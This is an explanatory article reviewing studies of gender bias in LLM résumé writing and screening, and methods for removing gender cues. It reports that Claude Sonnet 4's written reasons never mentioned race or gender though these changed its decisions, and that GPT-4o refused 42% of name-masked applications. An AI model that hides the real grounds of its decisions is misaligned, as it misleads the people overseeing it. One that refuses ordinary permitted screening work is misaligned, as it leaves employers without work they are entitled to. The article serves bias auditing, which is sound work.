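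### Opposite gaps in different occupations

*Automating Inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, found such gaps. It comes from a Bocconi University project on how LLMs write and screen résumés, which Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) had presented as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. In the experiment's public registration, Elass (2024) planned three conditions, in which the prompt identifies the job seeker as a woman, identifies the job seeker as a man, or leaves gender out.

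In a study described in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, an average of 60 for each model and occupation. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. According to Antipov, the résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness to colleagues and willingness to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion.

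After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier still identified the intended gender of 81% of the résumés. If women and men were equally common and the classifier's scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.89, close to the 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini's German résumés. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) rightly notes that the 81% figure applies to generated text and does not show how well an employer could identify the gender of real applicants.

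Averaged over all occupations, the models scored women and men almost equally. But in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men, and where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher by a similar amount.

A 2.7% difference in scores can matter near a cut-off. Suppose scores average 80 for men and 77.8 for women, with a standard deviation of 10 for both, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 90. About 16% of the men and 11% of the women would get interviews, an impact ratio of 0.7. In the researchers' simulation of hiring for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening.

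Both the writing and the scoring contributed to the gap. The models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed the stated gender from female to male, and the wording that the models had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. An auditor can separate these effects by scoring each résumé under both labels. Here is an invented example for a male-dominated job:

| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
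|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80.0 | 78.7 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 79.1 | 77.8 |

The full gap is 2.2 points. The label accounts for 1.3 points and the wording for 0.9, so deleting the label would leave a gap of 0.9 points.

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries that were 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference reached about $186. A woman who asks an LLM what salary to request could therefore ask for too little without knowing that it would have recommended more to a man.

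Giving the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience reduced the gender differences in the résumés they wrote, but the models still scored women and men differently. Asking them to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every type of occupation, over seven times the gap the instruction might be meant to correct. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that many companies rely on instructions of this kind.

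Carrasco Farré also thinks that the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, and that audits should examine each occupation separately. A Mexican study supports the pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) gave an LLM more than 14,000 synthetic CVs in six occupational categories and switched only the name and the stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher when presented as men's for masculine jobs such as truck driving, and men's CVs scored higher when presented as women's for nursing and primary school teaching.

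The Bocconi experiment used English prompts and invented applicants, so it measures how models behave, not how many women lost interviews. The results also depended on how the researchers indicated gender. When they used names instead of an explicit label, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 recommended higher pay for them.

### Hobbies in place of names

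Many employers remove names before screening, and a test that swaps names can't show how a system behaves without them. The Singapore study by Tan and colleagues instead used details that often survive anonymisation. They took 100 job descriptions from 20 occupations and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each, with small weaknesses so that scores could rise as well as fall. They then added a section with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies.

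The added details came in eight sets, one for each combination of gender and four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), with five variations per set. Including the original, that made 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in total. A man's résumé might mention the robotics club, building custom PCs or following mixed martial arts, while a woman's might mention baking pastries.

The team first checked that these details reveal gender, using the F1 score. For each gender, this score combines the share of people given that label who are labeled correctly with the share of people of that gender who are identified. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models they tested scored between 0.911 and 0.980, and 32 volunteers scored 0.96.

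For Gemini 3 Flash, they also added the details one category at a time:

| Details in the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.980 |

Eighteen models then judged the résumés in two ways. One was a direct comparison, in which the model chose between a résumé with the added section and the original without it, or declared a tie. Tan and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Since the qualifications were identical, every group should have had a win rate of 0.5. On average, the models' win rates were about 0.1 away from 0.5, and the gap between the most and least favoured of the eight groups was 6.5 percentage points.

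In the other task, the model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. All 41 résumés should have tied, which would give every group a rate of 100%. The average was about 30%, and the best and worst groups were 6.3 points apart. The low average doesn't mean that the scores differed widely, because a one-point lead is enough to break a tie. If 40 résumés score 92 and one scores 93, only that one reaches the top. A shortlist with a single place works the same way.

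Ethnicity mattered more than gender in both tasks. When the models scored résumés separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, by about one position out of eight. In the direct comparisons, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian applicants but below them among Indian and Malay applicants.

Tan and colleagues repeated both tasks, asking the models for two or three sentences of reasons before each decision. The gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. Some models improved and others got worse, and none of the tests for a consistent direction of change across models was significant. So there is no good evidence that asking for reasons makes a model fairer, and only weak evidence that it makes a model less fair.

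### What artificial markers can't show

The details in the Singapore résumés were deliberately stereotypical, and a résumé with all of them contains more gender cues than most real ones. The study shows that models can react to such details, but the gaps for ordinary applicants could be much smaller. Tan and colleagues present the results as a measure of vulnerability to conspicuous cues, not as an estimate of real discrimination.

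It is also hard to find a masculine hobby and a feminine one that are equally irrelevant to a job. The robotics club may suggest technical interest, so an employer could reasonably prefer it to baking. The team replies that the ranking of the eight groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, and that the Chinese version still won most often when only the stated language differed. Both replies mainly address ethnicity, which determined most of the ranking, so the objection still seems fair for gender.

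The original résumé had no section on interests, so a win rate of 0.6 against it may mean that the model favors candidates who mention interests, whatever they are. The difference between women's and men's win rates is therefore more informative than the distance of either from 0.5.

An auditor can reduce these problems by testing each hobby with both male and female names. If the robotics club adds three points to both Anna's and Adam's scores, the model is scoring the club itself. Women may still be at a disadvantage if fewer of them join robotics clubs, but the employer can then ask whether robotics matters for the job. If only Adam's score rises, the model is scoring the same experience differently by gender, which is much harder to defend.

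### Masculine and feminine wording within one gender

A system may treat Anna and Adam identically but still favor some women over others based on how they write. Researchers call this *social norm bias*, in which the system rewards people whose wording is more masculine, or more feminine, than that of others of the same gender.

Suppose an engineering company receives cover letters from 100 women and 100 men and shortlists 30 of each. The impact ratio is 1, and swapping male and female names doesn't change who is shortlisted. But of the 50 women with the most masculine wording, 24 are shortlisted, compared with only 6 of the other 50. A woman who writes in a typically feminine way is a quarter as likely to be shortlisted as one who doesn't, and neither the impact ratio nor the name-swap test reveals this difference.

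To find this, the auditor can take a leakage classifier trained on other applicants for the same job and use its estimated probability that a text is a woman's as a measure of how feminine the text is. Then, for women only, the auditor fits

screening score = α + β × femininity + γ × qualifications.

If β is −6, a woman whose letter has a femininity of 0.9 scores 3.6 points lower than an equally qualified woman whose letter has a femininity of 0.3. The auditor repeats the analysis for men and for each type of job, since the preferred style may differ between engineering and nursing.

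This comparison is weak because the classifier's estimate reflects everything in the text that differs between women and men, including their experience, and a list of qualifications rarely captures all of that. A stronger test is to rewrite each letter in two styles without changing the facts. "I delivered the project two weeks early" could become "I was happy to help deliver the project two weeks early". People who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm that both versions describe the same achievement. Even these two may not, because "help" may suggest a smaller role. Using several rewrites of each letter, all of similar length, makes it less likely that one clumsy sentence produces the result.

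Signing both versions with a woman's name and with a man's name shows whether the system scores the same style differently for women and men. He and Kang's human raters preferred feminine language in women's letters. If a model learned that preference, it would give a woman a lower score for using less feminine language to seem more suitable.

### Why the results conflict

These studies appear to disagree about whether LLMs favour women or men, probably in large part because they tested different jobs. Gao and colleagues used advertisements with titles containing words such as "assistant", "coordinator" and "analyst", and women may be common in some of these jobs. A model that followed the pattern in the Bocconi experiment would favour women in a sample full of administrative assistants and men in a sample full of electricians. Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B, so the use of newer models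 alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The choice of model still matters, as the contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors suggests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, reported that some models scored men's résumés lower, which they described as "overdebiasing". *Alignment training*, which developers use to make a model follow instructions and behave as they intend, may have pushed some models too far towards favouring women. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, conclude from tests of 29 models in 177 occupations that this training increases the part gender plays.

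The effect of gender can also differ between ethnic groups. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment by An and colleagues, who randomised gender and race together for five leading models. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but scored Black men lower. Suppose white men, white women and Black women all average 80 points and Black men average 78. With equal numbers in each group, women average one point more than men, but only because Black men score lower, so a swap test that used only white names would not detect the gap.

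The task a model is given can also affect the result. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between matched CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. In a later set of experiments for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) found that models favoured women when choosing between two candidates but came close to parity when rating candidates one at a time.

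Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose it favours women by a fifth of a point on a 100-point scale. If it separately rates two CVs that differ only in the candidate's name, and rounds to whole numbers, both will usually get the same rating. If it has to pick one of the two, that slight preference can decide every case. Real candidates differ in many other ways, so this forced choice exaggerates how often gender would decide a real competition. However, a rating test with coarse scores may miss a preference that does decide close competitions.

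Choosing between two candidates also brings in the order of the CVs. Rozado found that most models tended to pick the candidate listed first. If a tester always lists the woman first, that habit looks like a preference for women. Showing each pair in both orders separates the two. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs in this way, with these results:

| Choice in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The woman both times | 22 |
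| The man both times | 10 |
| Whoever came first both times | 60 |
| Whoever came second both times | 8 |

The woman wins 112 of the 200 decisions, or 56%, and the candidate listed first wins 152, or 76%. Position therefore has a far larger effect than gender. Randomising the order keeps position from biasing the estimate of the gender gap, but the employer's system still prefers whoever is listed first. If that system lists candidates by the time they applied, and men tend to apply sooner, this preference will favour men even after the employer has removed every gender cue from the CVs.

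## Removing gender cues from the text and from the model

An employer can remove gender cues from applications before a screening model reads them, or change the model so that it relies less on gender. Researchers call both *degendering*. Methods that remove more gender information can also remove information about skills and experience.

### Names, contact details and gendered words

The mildest method is to delete stated gender, as in a leakage test, by removing names, contact details, titles, pronouns and gendered words. Almost none of this bears on the job, so the screening model loses very little relevant information. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also removed the names and locations of colleges, since a women's college reveals gender, and any mention of a husband, a wife or being a mother or father.

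Gendered words have to be replaced for both women and men. If a program changes "waitress" to "server" but leaves "waiter" alone, "server" becomes a sign that the applicant is a woman. Deletions can also reveal gender. "Captain of the [deleted] chess club" probably refers to a women's club, because men rarely write "men's chess club".

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, measured how much gender information this kind of scrubbing leaves behind. They used FairCVdb, which contains 24,000 synthetic job profiles, each with a short biography and details such as education and experience. They encoded the biographies with nine *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Classifiers identified gender correctly 97% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies and about 75% to 80%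 of the time with the scrubbed ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

An earlier study of the same profiles, *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), reported that gender could be predicted with accuracy close to chance after the inputs were scrubbed. Its classifier took as input the internal representation of a model trained to score candidates. That model had probably discarded much of the gender information still in the text. An auditor should therefore state whether a leakage score describes the text or a particular model's internal representation.

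### Deleting words from 709,000 résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc tested the limits of deleting gender cues from résumés. They used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender and whether they got a callback. They then matched men with similarly qualified women, which left 348,000 résumés, half of them women's. To compare skills, they averaged the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the skills and job titles in each résumé, and required matched résumés to have a similarity of at least 0.7.

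They then deleted text in four stages:

1. Names, email addresses, LinkedIn identifiers and web links.
2. A list of 29 gendered words, such as "she", "fraternity" and "salesman".
3. Hobbies, using Wikipedia's list of hobbies.
4. The words that best predicted gender according to SHAP values, from the top 100 to the top 40,000.

The table shows the AUC for all applicants in the test set and the average AUC among people who applied for the same job. BigBird is a neural network for long documents.

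| Text removed | Classifier | AUC | AUC within jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, before matching | TF-IDF | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Nothing, after matching | TF-IDF | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names and contact details | TF-IDF | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Also gendered words | TF-IDF | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Also hobbies | TF-IDF | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Also the top 100 words | BigBird | 0.81 | 0.80 |
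| Top 500 | BigBird | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Top 1,000 | BigBird | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Top 2,000 | BigBird | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Top 5,000 | BigBird | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Top 10,000 | BigBird | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Top 20,000 | BigBird | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Top 30,000 | BigBird | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Top 40,000 | BigBird | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Removing names and contact details made the largest difference among the milder deletions. Removing hobbies hardly mattered, although hobbies were a strong cue in the Singapore résumés, where the researchers had added stereotypical ones. Perhaps few applicants to IT firms list hobbies, or few describe them in words on Wikipedia's list.

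Some of the remaining leakage was easy to avoid. After the first three stages, the words that best predicted gender still included "actress", "mom", "lady", "brother" and "his". The list of gendered words contained "he" and "him" but not "his", and "sorority" and "fraternity" but not the Greek letters in their names, such as "gamma" and "psi", which were also among the strongest cues. A longer list would have removed these words with little loss of useful information, but other strong cues, such as "forklift" and "receptionist", describe people's work experience.

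Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict callbacks from the résumé and job details, and tested it on the same edited résumés. Its performance began to fall only after the gender AUC had dropped to about 0.7, which in the table corresponds to removing roughly the top 10,000 words. By the time gender was almost unpredictable, the screening model was useless. Booth and colleagues found the same problem with recorded voices.

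The researchers did not retrain the gender classifier after the SHAP-based deletions, so these AUCs may understate the leakage. For example, if "ballet" and "choreography" usually appear in the same résumés, the original classifier might rely on "ballet". Deleting "ballet" would remove that cue, but a new classifier or a screening model trained on the edited résumés could learn to use "choreography" instead. A fair test of deletion therefore requires training a new leakage classifier at every stage.

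The loss of screening accuracy may be overstated for a similar reason. The researchers appear to have tested one screening model on every version, and a model trained on complete résumés will do badly when thousands of different words are missing. One trained on the edited text might do better. The screening model also learned from past callbacks, so if recruiters had favoured one gender, some of the drop in accuracy would come from the model no longer reproducing that bias. The threshold of 0.7 is therefore specific to this experiment.

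### Deleting the words that a biased model uses

Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the words that predict gender. An employer could instead look for the gendered words that influence the screening model's scores, and there may be far fewer of these. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues tested this approach in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, using FairCVdb. Each profile in FairCVdb has a fair score, calculated from qualifications and labour sector, and a second score deliberately biased against women.

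The researchers trained a scoring tool on each set. The tool received the candidate's qualifications and biography, encoded by the language model BERT, but no gender field. When trained on fair scores, it produced a top 500 that was 51% women. When trained on biased scores, it produced a top 500 that was 31% women, an impact ratio of 0.44, because the tool had inferred gender from the biographies.

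To correct the biased tool, the researchers:

1. Used *integrated gradients* to estimate each word's influence on a score. This method moves from a blank text to the real one in small steps and adds up how much each word changes the score along the way.
2. Took the 20 most influential words in each profile and listed the commonest for women and men in each of four labour sectors.
3. Replaced the gendered words they found, along with names, with a neutral marker.
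4. Retrained the tool on the same biased scores.

The lists for women included "husband", "children" and "family". In the education sector, "psychology" appeared on the women's list and "engineering" on the men's. After retraining, women made up 49% of the shortlist and the impact ratio was 0.97. The tool also found 75% of the 500 candidates with the best fair scores, up from 71%, because it no longer passed over qualified women.

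FairCVdb is a favourable setting for deleting gender cues. Its fair scores are balanced between women and men by design, so a tool loses little accuracy by ignoring gender. In real hiring, qualifications may differ between women and men, and a school hiring an engineering teacher needs the word "engineering" even if it also signals gender.

### Rewriting applications with an LLM

Deletion leaves an applicant's writing style largely intact. An employer could have an LLM rewrite every application in the same style, or translate it into another language and back, which Petkova and colleagues have proposed as a way to reduce implicit gender cues.

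Rewriting can add gender cues. In the German résumé audit, LLMs given an applicant's name used different neutral words for women and men, so the rewriting model should receive the text only after the name is removed. Even then, it might infer gender from a mention of a netball club and word the text differently as a result. Translation can also add cues, because some languages mark gender where others don't. The English "engineer" has to become *ingeniero* or *ingeniera* in Spanish, and a translation program may use the form that fits the stereotype.

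The model may also change the facts. If it rewrites "I was happy to help with the accounts of a sports club" as "Managed the accounts of a sports club", it removes a possibly feminine style but also gives the applicant a bigger role. If it exaggerates some applicants' roles and not others', they can no longer be compared fairly. An employer should instruct the model to add nothing, then have people compare a sample of rewrites with the originals.

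Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert American résumés into a standard Japanese format, then included it among the models that scored them. They warn that a model may recognise or favour its own style. Such a preference could not affect their comparison of women and men, because the résumés were identical, but in real hiring it could help applicants whose writing already resembles the model's.

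To find out whether rewriting has helped, a tester can train one leakage classifier on the original texts and another on the rewrites. A classifier trained only on the originals would miss any new cues in the rewrites.

### Projecting out a gender direction

The remaining methods leave the text alone and change the model's representation of it. A model represents a word or document as a vector, and differences in meaning often correspond to directions in the space of vectors. Researchers can estimate a gender direction from the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". If g is that direction, with length 1, they remove it from a vector v by calculating

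v′ = v − (v · g) g.

The product v · g measures how far v extends along the gender direction. After the subtraction, every word has a value of zero in that direction.

Parasurama and Sedoc tested word vectors that other researchers had treated in this way. They used the vectors to represent résumés from which they had already removed names, gendered words and hobbies. The gender AUC was 0.68 with ordinary vectors and 0.67 with the treated ones.

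The method did so little because it removes only one direction, while women's and men's résumés differ in many. Suppose each word vector has just two numbers, and the first is the gender direction. "Ballet" is (0.5, 0.8) and "forklift" is (−0.4, −0.7). Projection changes them to (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.7). This removes the association between "ballet" and "she" that came from general language, but women in the sample still mention ballet more often, and a classifier can use the second number to tell the two words apart.

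*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes a more thorough method called LEACE, which uses examples labelled by gender to edit the vectors so that women's and men's have the same average. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers, can then no longer recover gender from those examples. A neural network still might, because two groups with the same average can differ in other ways. For example, if half the women have a value of −1, the other half have 1, and all the men have 0, both groups average 0, but a neural network could learn that 0 means a man.

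### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* makes a model discard gender while it learns to score applicants. The model has three parts: an encoder that turns the application into a vector, a scorer that predicts the applicant's rating from that vector, and an adversary that tries to predict gender from it. In each round of training:

1. The scorer learns to predict ratings more accurately.
2. The adversary learns to predict gender more accurately.
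3. The encoder changes so that the scorer does better and the adversary does worse.

The encoder therefore minimises

scoring error − λ × adversary's error,

where λ sets the importance of hiding gender. Raising λ usually removes more gender information at the expense of accuracy. The employer needs gender labels for training but not for scoring new applicants. It also needs to be able to train the model, which rules out most LLMs that employers rent from another company.

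Peña and colleagues used this as their second method. Women made up 46% of the shortlist, and the impact ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.97 for deleting words. However, the adversarial tool found 83% of the best candidates, compared with 75% after deleting words and 78% for the tool trained on fair scores. A tool trained on biased scores would not normally beat one trained on the right answers, so some of this advantage may be due to chance or to the training settings. A plot of the adversarial tool's internal vectors still showed separate groups of women and men within each labour sector.

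Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys asked whether adversarial training can replace text scrubbing. They trained models on FairCVdb's biased scores, with and without each method. In every case, they chose training settings partly for fairness. The table gives averages over the nine embedding models, based on each model's top 100 candidates. The last column shows the share of the 100 candidates with the highest fair scores who were also in the model's top 100, averaged over women and men.

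| Biographies | Adversarial training | Impact ratio | Best candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.28 | 67% |
| Original | Yes | 0.55 | 76% |
| Scrubbed | No | 0.75 | 74% |
| Scrubbed | Yes | 0.76 | 78% |

Scrubbing improved the impact ratio more than adversarial training did. Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text barely changed the ratio overall, but the effect varied by embedding model. The ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.89 with one model and fell from 0.92 to 0.67 with another. Choosing 100 people at random from two equal groups would give an average ratio of about 0.85, so the scrubbed results are closer to parity than they look.

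Results on real résumés are similar. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022), adversarial training lowered the AUC for predicting gender from 0.94 to 0.82 and barely reduced accuracy in predicting the applicant's industry. It also eliminated the salary difference between the jobs a program recommended to women and men. An AUC of 0.82 is still high, so a model can stop producing one gap while its representation still contains much information about gender.

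In *Don't Judge Me by My Face* (2021), Hemamou and colleagues applied an indirect form of adversarial training to recorded video interviews. They point out that people who claim their interview models are fair rarely prove that the models don't use gender or ethnicity.

Some employers can't collect gender labels, and in some countries the law forbids it. Hemamou and Coleman (2022), in *Delivering Fairness in Human Resources AI*, therefore used names instead. Both worked for iCIMS, a hiring software company. Their method first compresses a vector for each name so that it keeps whatever the name has in common with the person's CV, which turns out to include gender and ethnicity. It then trains the CV model to minimise

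scoring error + λ × mutual information between the CV vector and the name vector.

If the model succeeds, an applicant's name no longer helps predict their CV vector. This reduces the information the vector carries about both gender and ethnicity. To test this, Hemamou and Coleman trained new classifiers on the finished vectors, which is a much better test than checking whether the original adversary failed. The method depends on names that signal gender, so it will probably work less well for Chinese names in Latin letters. It also needs another solution for names that have no vector.

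### Editing gender directions inside an LLM

Karvonen and Marks edited LLMs without retraining them. As an LLM reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector of *activations* for every token. The researchers carried out the following steps at each layer:

1. They ran the model on short synthetic descriptions of people, labelled by gender, and averaged the activations for women and for men.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation, so that a few very large activations would not dominate. Scaled to length 1, this gives the gender direction u.
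3. They found the women's and men's average positions along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. When the model screened an applicant, they moved every activation vector v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose women average 4 along the gender direction and men average 2, so b is 3. If an applicant's activations are at 4.6, the edit subtracts 1.6, and it moves every other applicant to 3 as well. Ordinary projection would set everyone to 0, a value the model may rarely encounter, and in early tests this left some models unable to give valid answers. The researchers edited a race direction at the same time and in the same way.

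They tested four open-weight models on real résumés from information technology, changing the names and pronouns. Under realistic conditions, the unedited models favoured women over men and Black over white applicants, though the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. After the edit, the gaps in interview rates were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5.

The edit also reduced racial gaps when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from other kinds of text. They did not report an equivalent test for gender, so it is less clear whether the method would remove the effect of cues such as a women's college or a netball club.

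The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It could also change the share of applicants a model accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%, while Mistral's fell from 40% to 33%.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. The largest gap they mention for any combination of model and prompt is 15 points. Raising the rate for the less favoured half of applicants by 15 points would raise the overall rate by only 7.5 points, but it actually rose by 13.5. An employer who edits a model this way should expect to adjust its cut-off.

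### Instructions and name-masking for closed models

Employers who use an LLM through a company's online service can't edit its activations, but they can hide the applicant's name or tell the model to ignore gender. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested both methods in Japanese. They presented 60 résumés under 12 female and 12 male names, all with the surname Sato, and had five models score them from 1 to 10.

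With the name visible and no special instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. Hoffstedde and colleagues then told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women still scored 0.14 points higher, and the reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The gap narrowed for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but widened slightly for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, but in the Bocconi experiment, asking for neutrality also changed almost nothing.

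Anti-bias instructions can look effective in a simple test and fail in use. Karvonen and Marks tried four, including a reminder of the law and a long statement about fair hiring. Gaps were close to zero when the prompt contained little besides the résumé. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from the company description made little difference. A test of an instruction should therefore use the employer's full prompt.

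The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing long technical experience, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

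Hoffstedde and colleagues masked names with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that replaces personal details with a placeholder. It caught every name. Among the four models they could analyze, the women's advantage was 0.139 points with names visible, and masking reduced it by 0.135 points.

The experiment's design guaranteed that drop. The two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so they were identical after masking and no real gender gap could remain. The result confirms that the filter worked, but real applications would still contain career gaps, hobbies and differences in style. Removing the names was also easy because each one appeared in a labelled field. Even with identical prompts and the temperature set to zero, the models gave different scores in 17% of pairs.

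The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to evaluate 42% of the masked applications. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a conflict between the placeholder and the model's safety filter. A neutral label such as "Candidate 17" might avoid the problem. Still, an employer should check for refusals before using any placeholder, because software that treats a refusal as a low score would reject those applicants.

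### Can gender be separated from an applicant?

All these methods treat gender as information that someone can remove without changing the rest of the applicant. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, argue that this misunderstands gender. They analyzed the marketing of companies that sell hiring tools, including Retorio, myInterview and HireVue. One company, Censia, treated race and gender as settings by offering an "anonymous mode" that recruiters could switch on and off.

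Drage and Mackereth see gender and race as systems of power that shape people's opportunities, how they present themselves and how others interpret them. Removing a name does not undo this. The employer still has an idea of a good candidate, and that candidate has historically been a white man. A tool that looks for "culture fit" will favour people who resemble the current staff. If recruiters then believe the process is neutral, they may overlook what some applicants need to be assessed fairly, and the company may not examine its own culture. Drage and Mackereth would rather see candidates from different backgrounds meet assessors from different backgrounds, so that candidates can do well without hiding who they are.

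The résumé data partly support them. Parasurama and Sedoc could make gender almost unpredictable only by deleting so much that the screening model became useless. If gender were a separate layer of information, they should have been able to remove it and keep the skills.

Karvonen and Marks, however, have a narrower aim that does not require gender to be separable from a person. They want to stop gender from influencing a decision such as an interview recommendation, and they accept that a model may still associate nursing with women. An employer can prevent Anna and Adam from getting different scores for the same résumé without a theory of what gender is. Drage and Mackereth did not test how the tools work, and they don't deny that such tools may help recruit a more diverse workforce. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to a company's claim that it has removed gender from hiring,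 but a much weaker objection to deleting a name that changes the result.

Their objection remains strong where the standard itself favours one gender. The bookkeeping program that rejected applicants with long career gaps already ignored names, so editing the applications further would have helped only if it hid the gaps. The employer has to decide whether a bookkeeper with a career gap is any worse at the job.

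## Judging whether blinding made the process fairer

An employer that removes gender cues from applications still has to check whether its decisions changed and whether they improved. One measurement isn't enough to show this, because the bookkeeping company's career-gap rule passed a name-swap test and its birth-month rule selected women and men about equally often.

### Four checks

An evaluator can run four checks on the same applicants before and after blinding:

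1. *Leakage*: train a new classifier on the blinded material and calculate how well it recovers gender.
2. *Swap test*: change the names and other stated gender in the original applications, send both versions through the whole system, including the blinding step, and compare the decisions.
3. *Selection rates*: compare the shares of women and men shortlisted, separately for each job.
4. *Validity*: measure how well the scores predict good performance, for women and men separately.

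The system should shortlist the same number of people each time. Otherwise a general rise or fall in scores could look like an effect on one gender.

These are the combinations that an employer is most likely to find after blinding:

| Leakage | Name-swap gap | Selection rates | Validity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Gap has narrowed | Unchanged | The model had relied on gender cues unrelated to the job |
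| High | None | Gap has not changed | Unchanged | Names mattered little, and the gap comes from surviving cues or from real differences between applicants |
| High | None | No gap before or after | Unchanged | The model makes little use of the surviving cues |
| Low | None | Nearly equal | Much lower | The model can no longer tell strong applicants from weak ones |
| High | None | Fewer women selected | Lower | Blinding removed information that had helped women |
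| Any | Still present | Any | Any | The blinding step missed a name, title or pronoun |

The second row is the hardest to interpret, and it resembles the best-documented case.

### Teaching applications with the names removed

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel, Huq and Tambe, covers the first three checks. The researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and recorded interview answers. Women made up 67% of these applicants. The district had no self-reported gender data, so a coder judged each applicant's gender from the videos.

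An LLM received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It summarised the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then gave ratings from 1 to 5, the last of which was for whether the district should hire the applicant.

For the swap test, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They changed the name, title, pronouns and college, and drew each name from a list of 20 for that group. When they asked the models to state the applicant's gender, accuracy in identifying the intended gender was usually above 90%.

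Researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Mistral models and four Claude models. Women's versions received moderately higher ratings than men's. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow official guidance against discrimination, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

By the time the study appeared in a journal, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, it covered eleven models. In the *Supplemental Material*, they convert the differences in ratings into hiring rates. The gaps were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest cut-offs. One model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave no usable rating in 26% of cases, and this happened 1.5 percentage points more often for women. An employer who treated a missing rating as a rejection would have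 added a gap that was not in the ratings.

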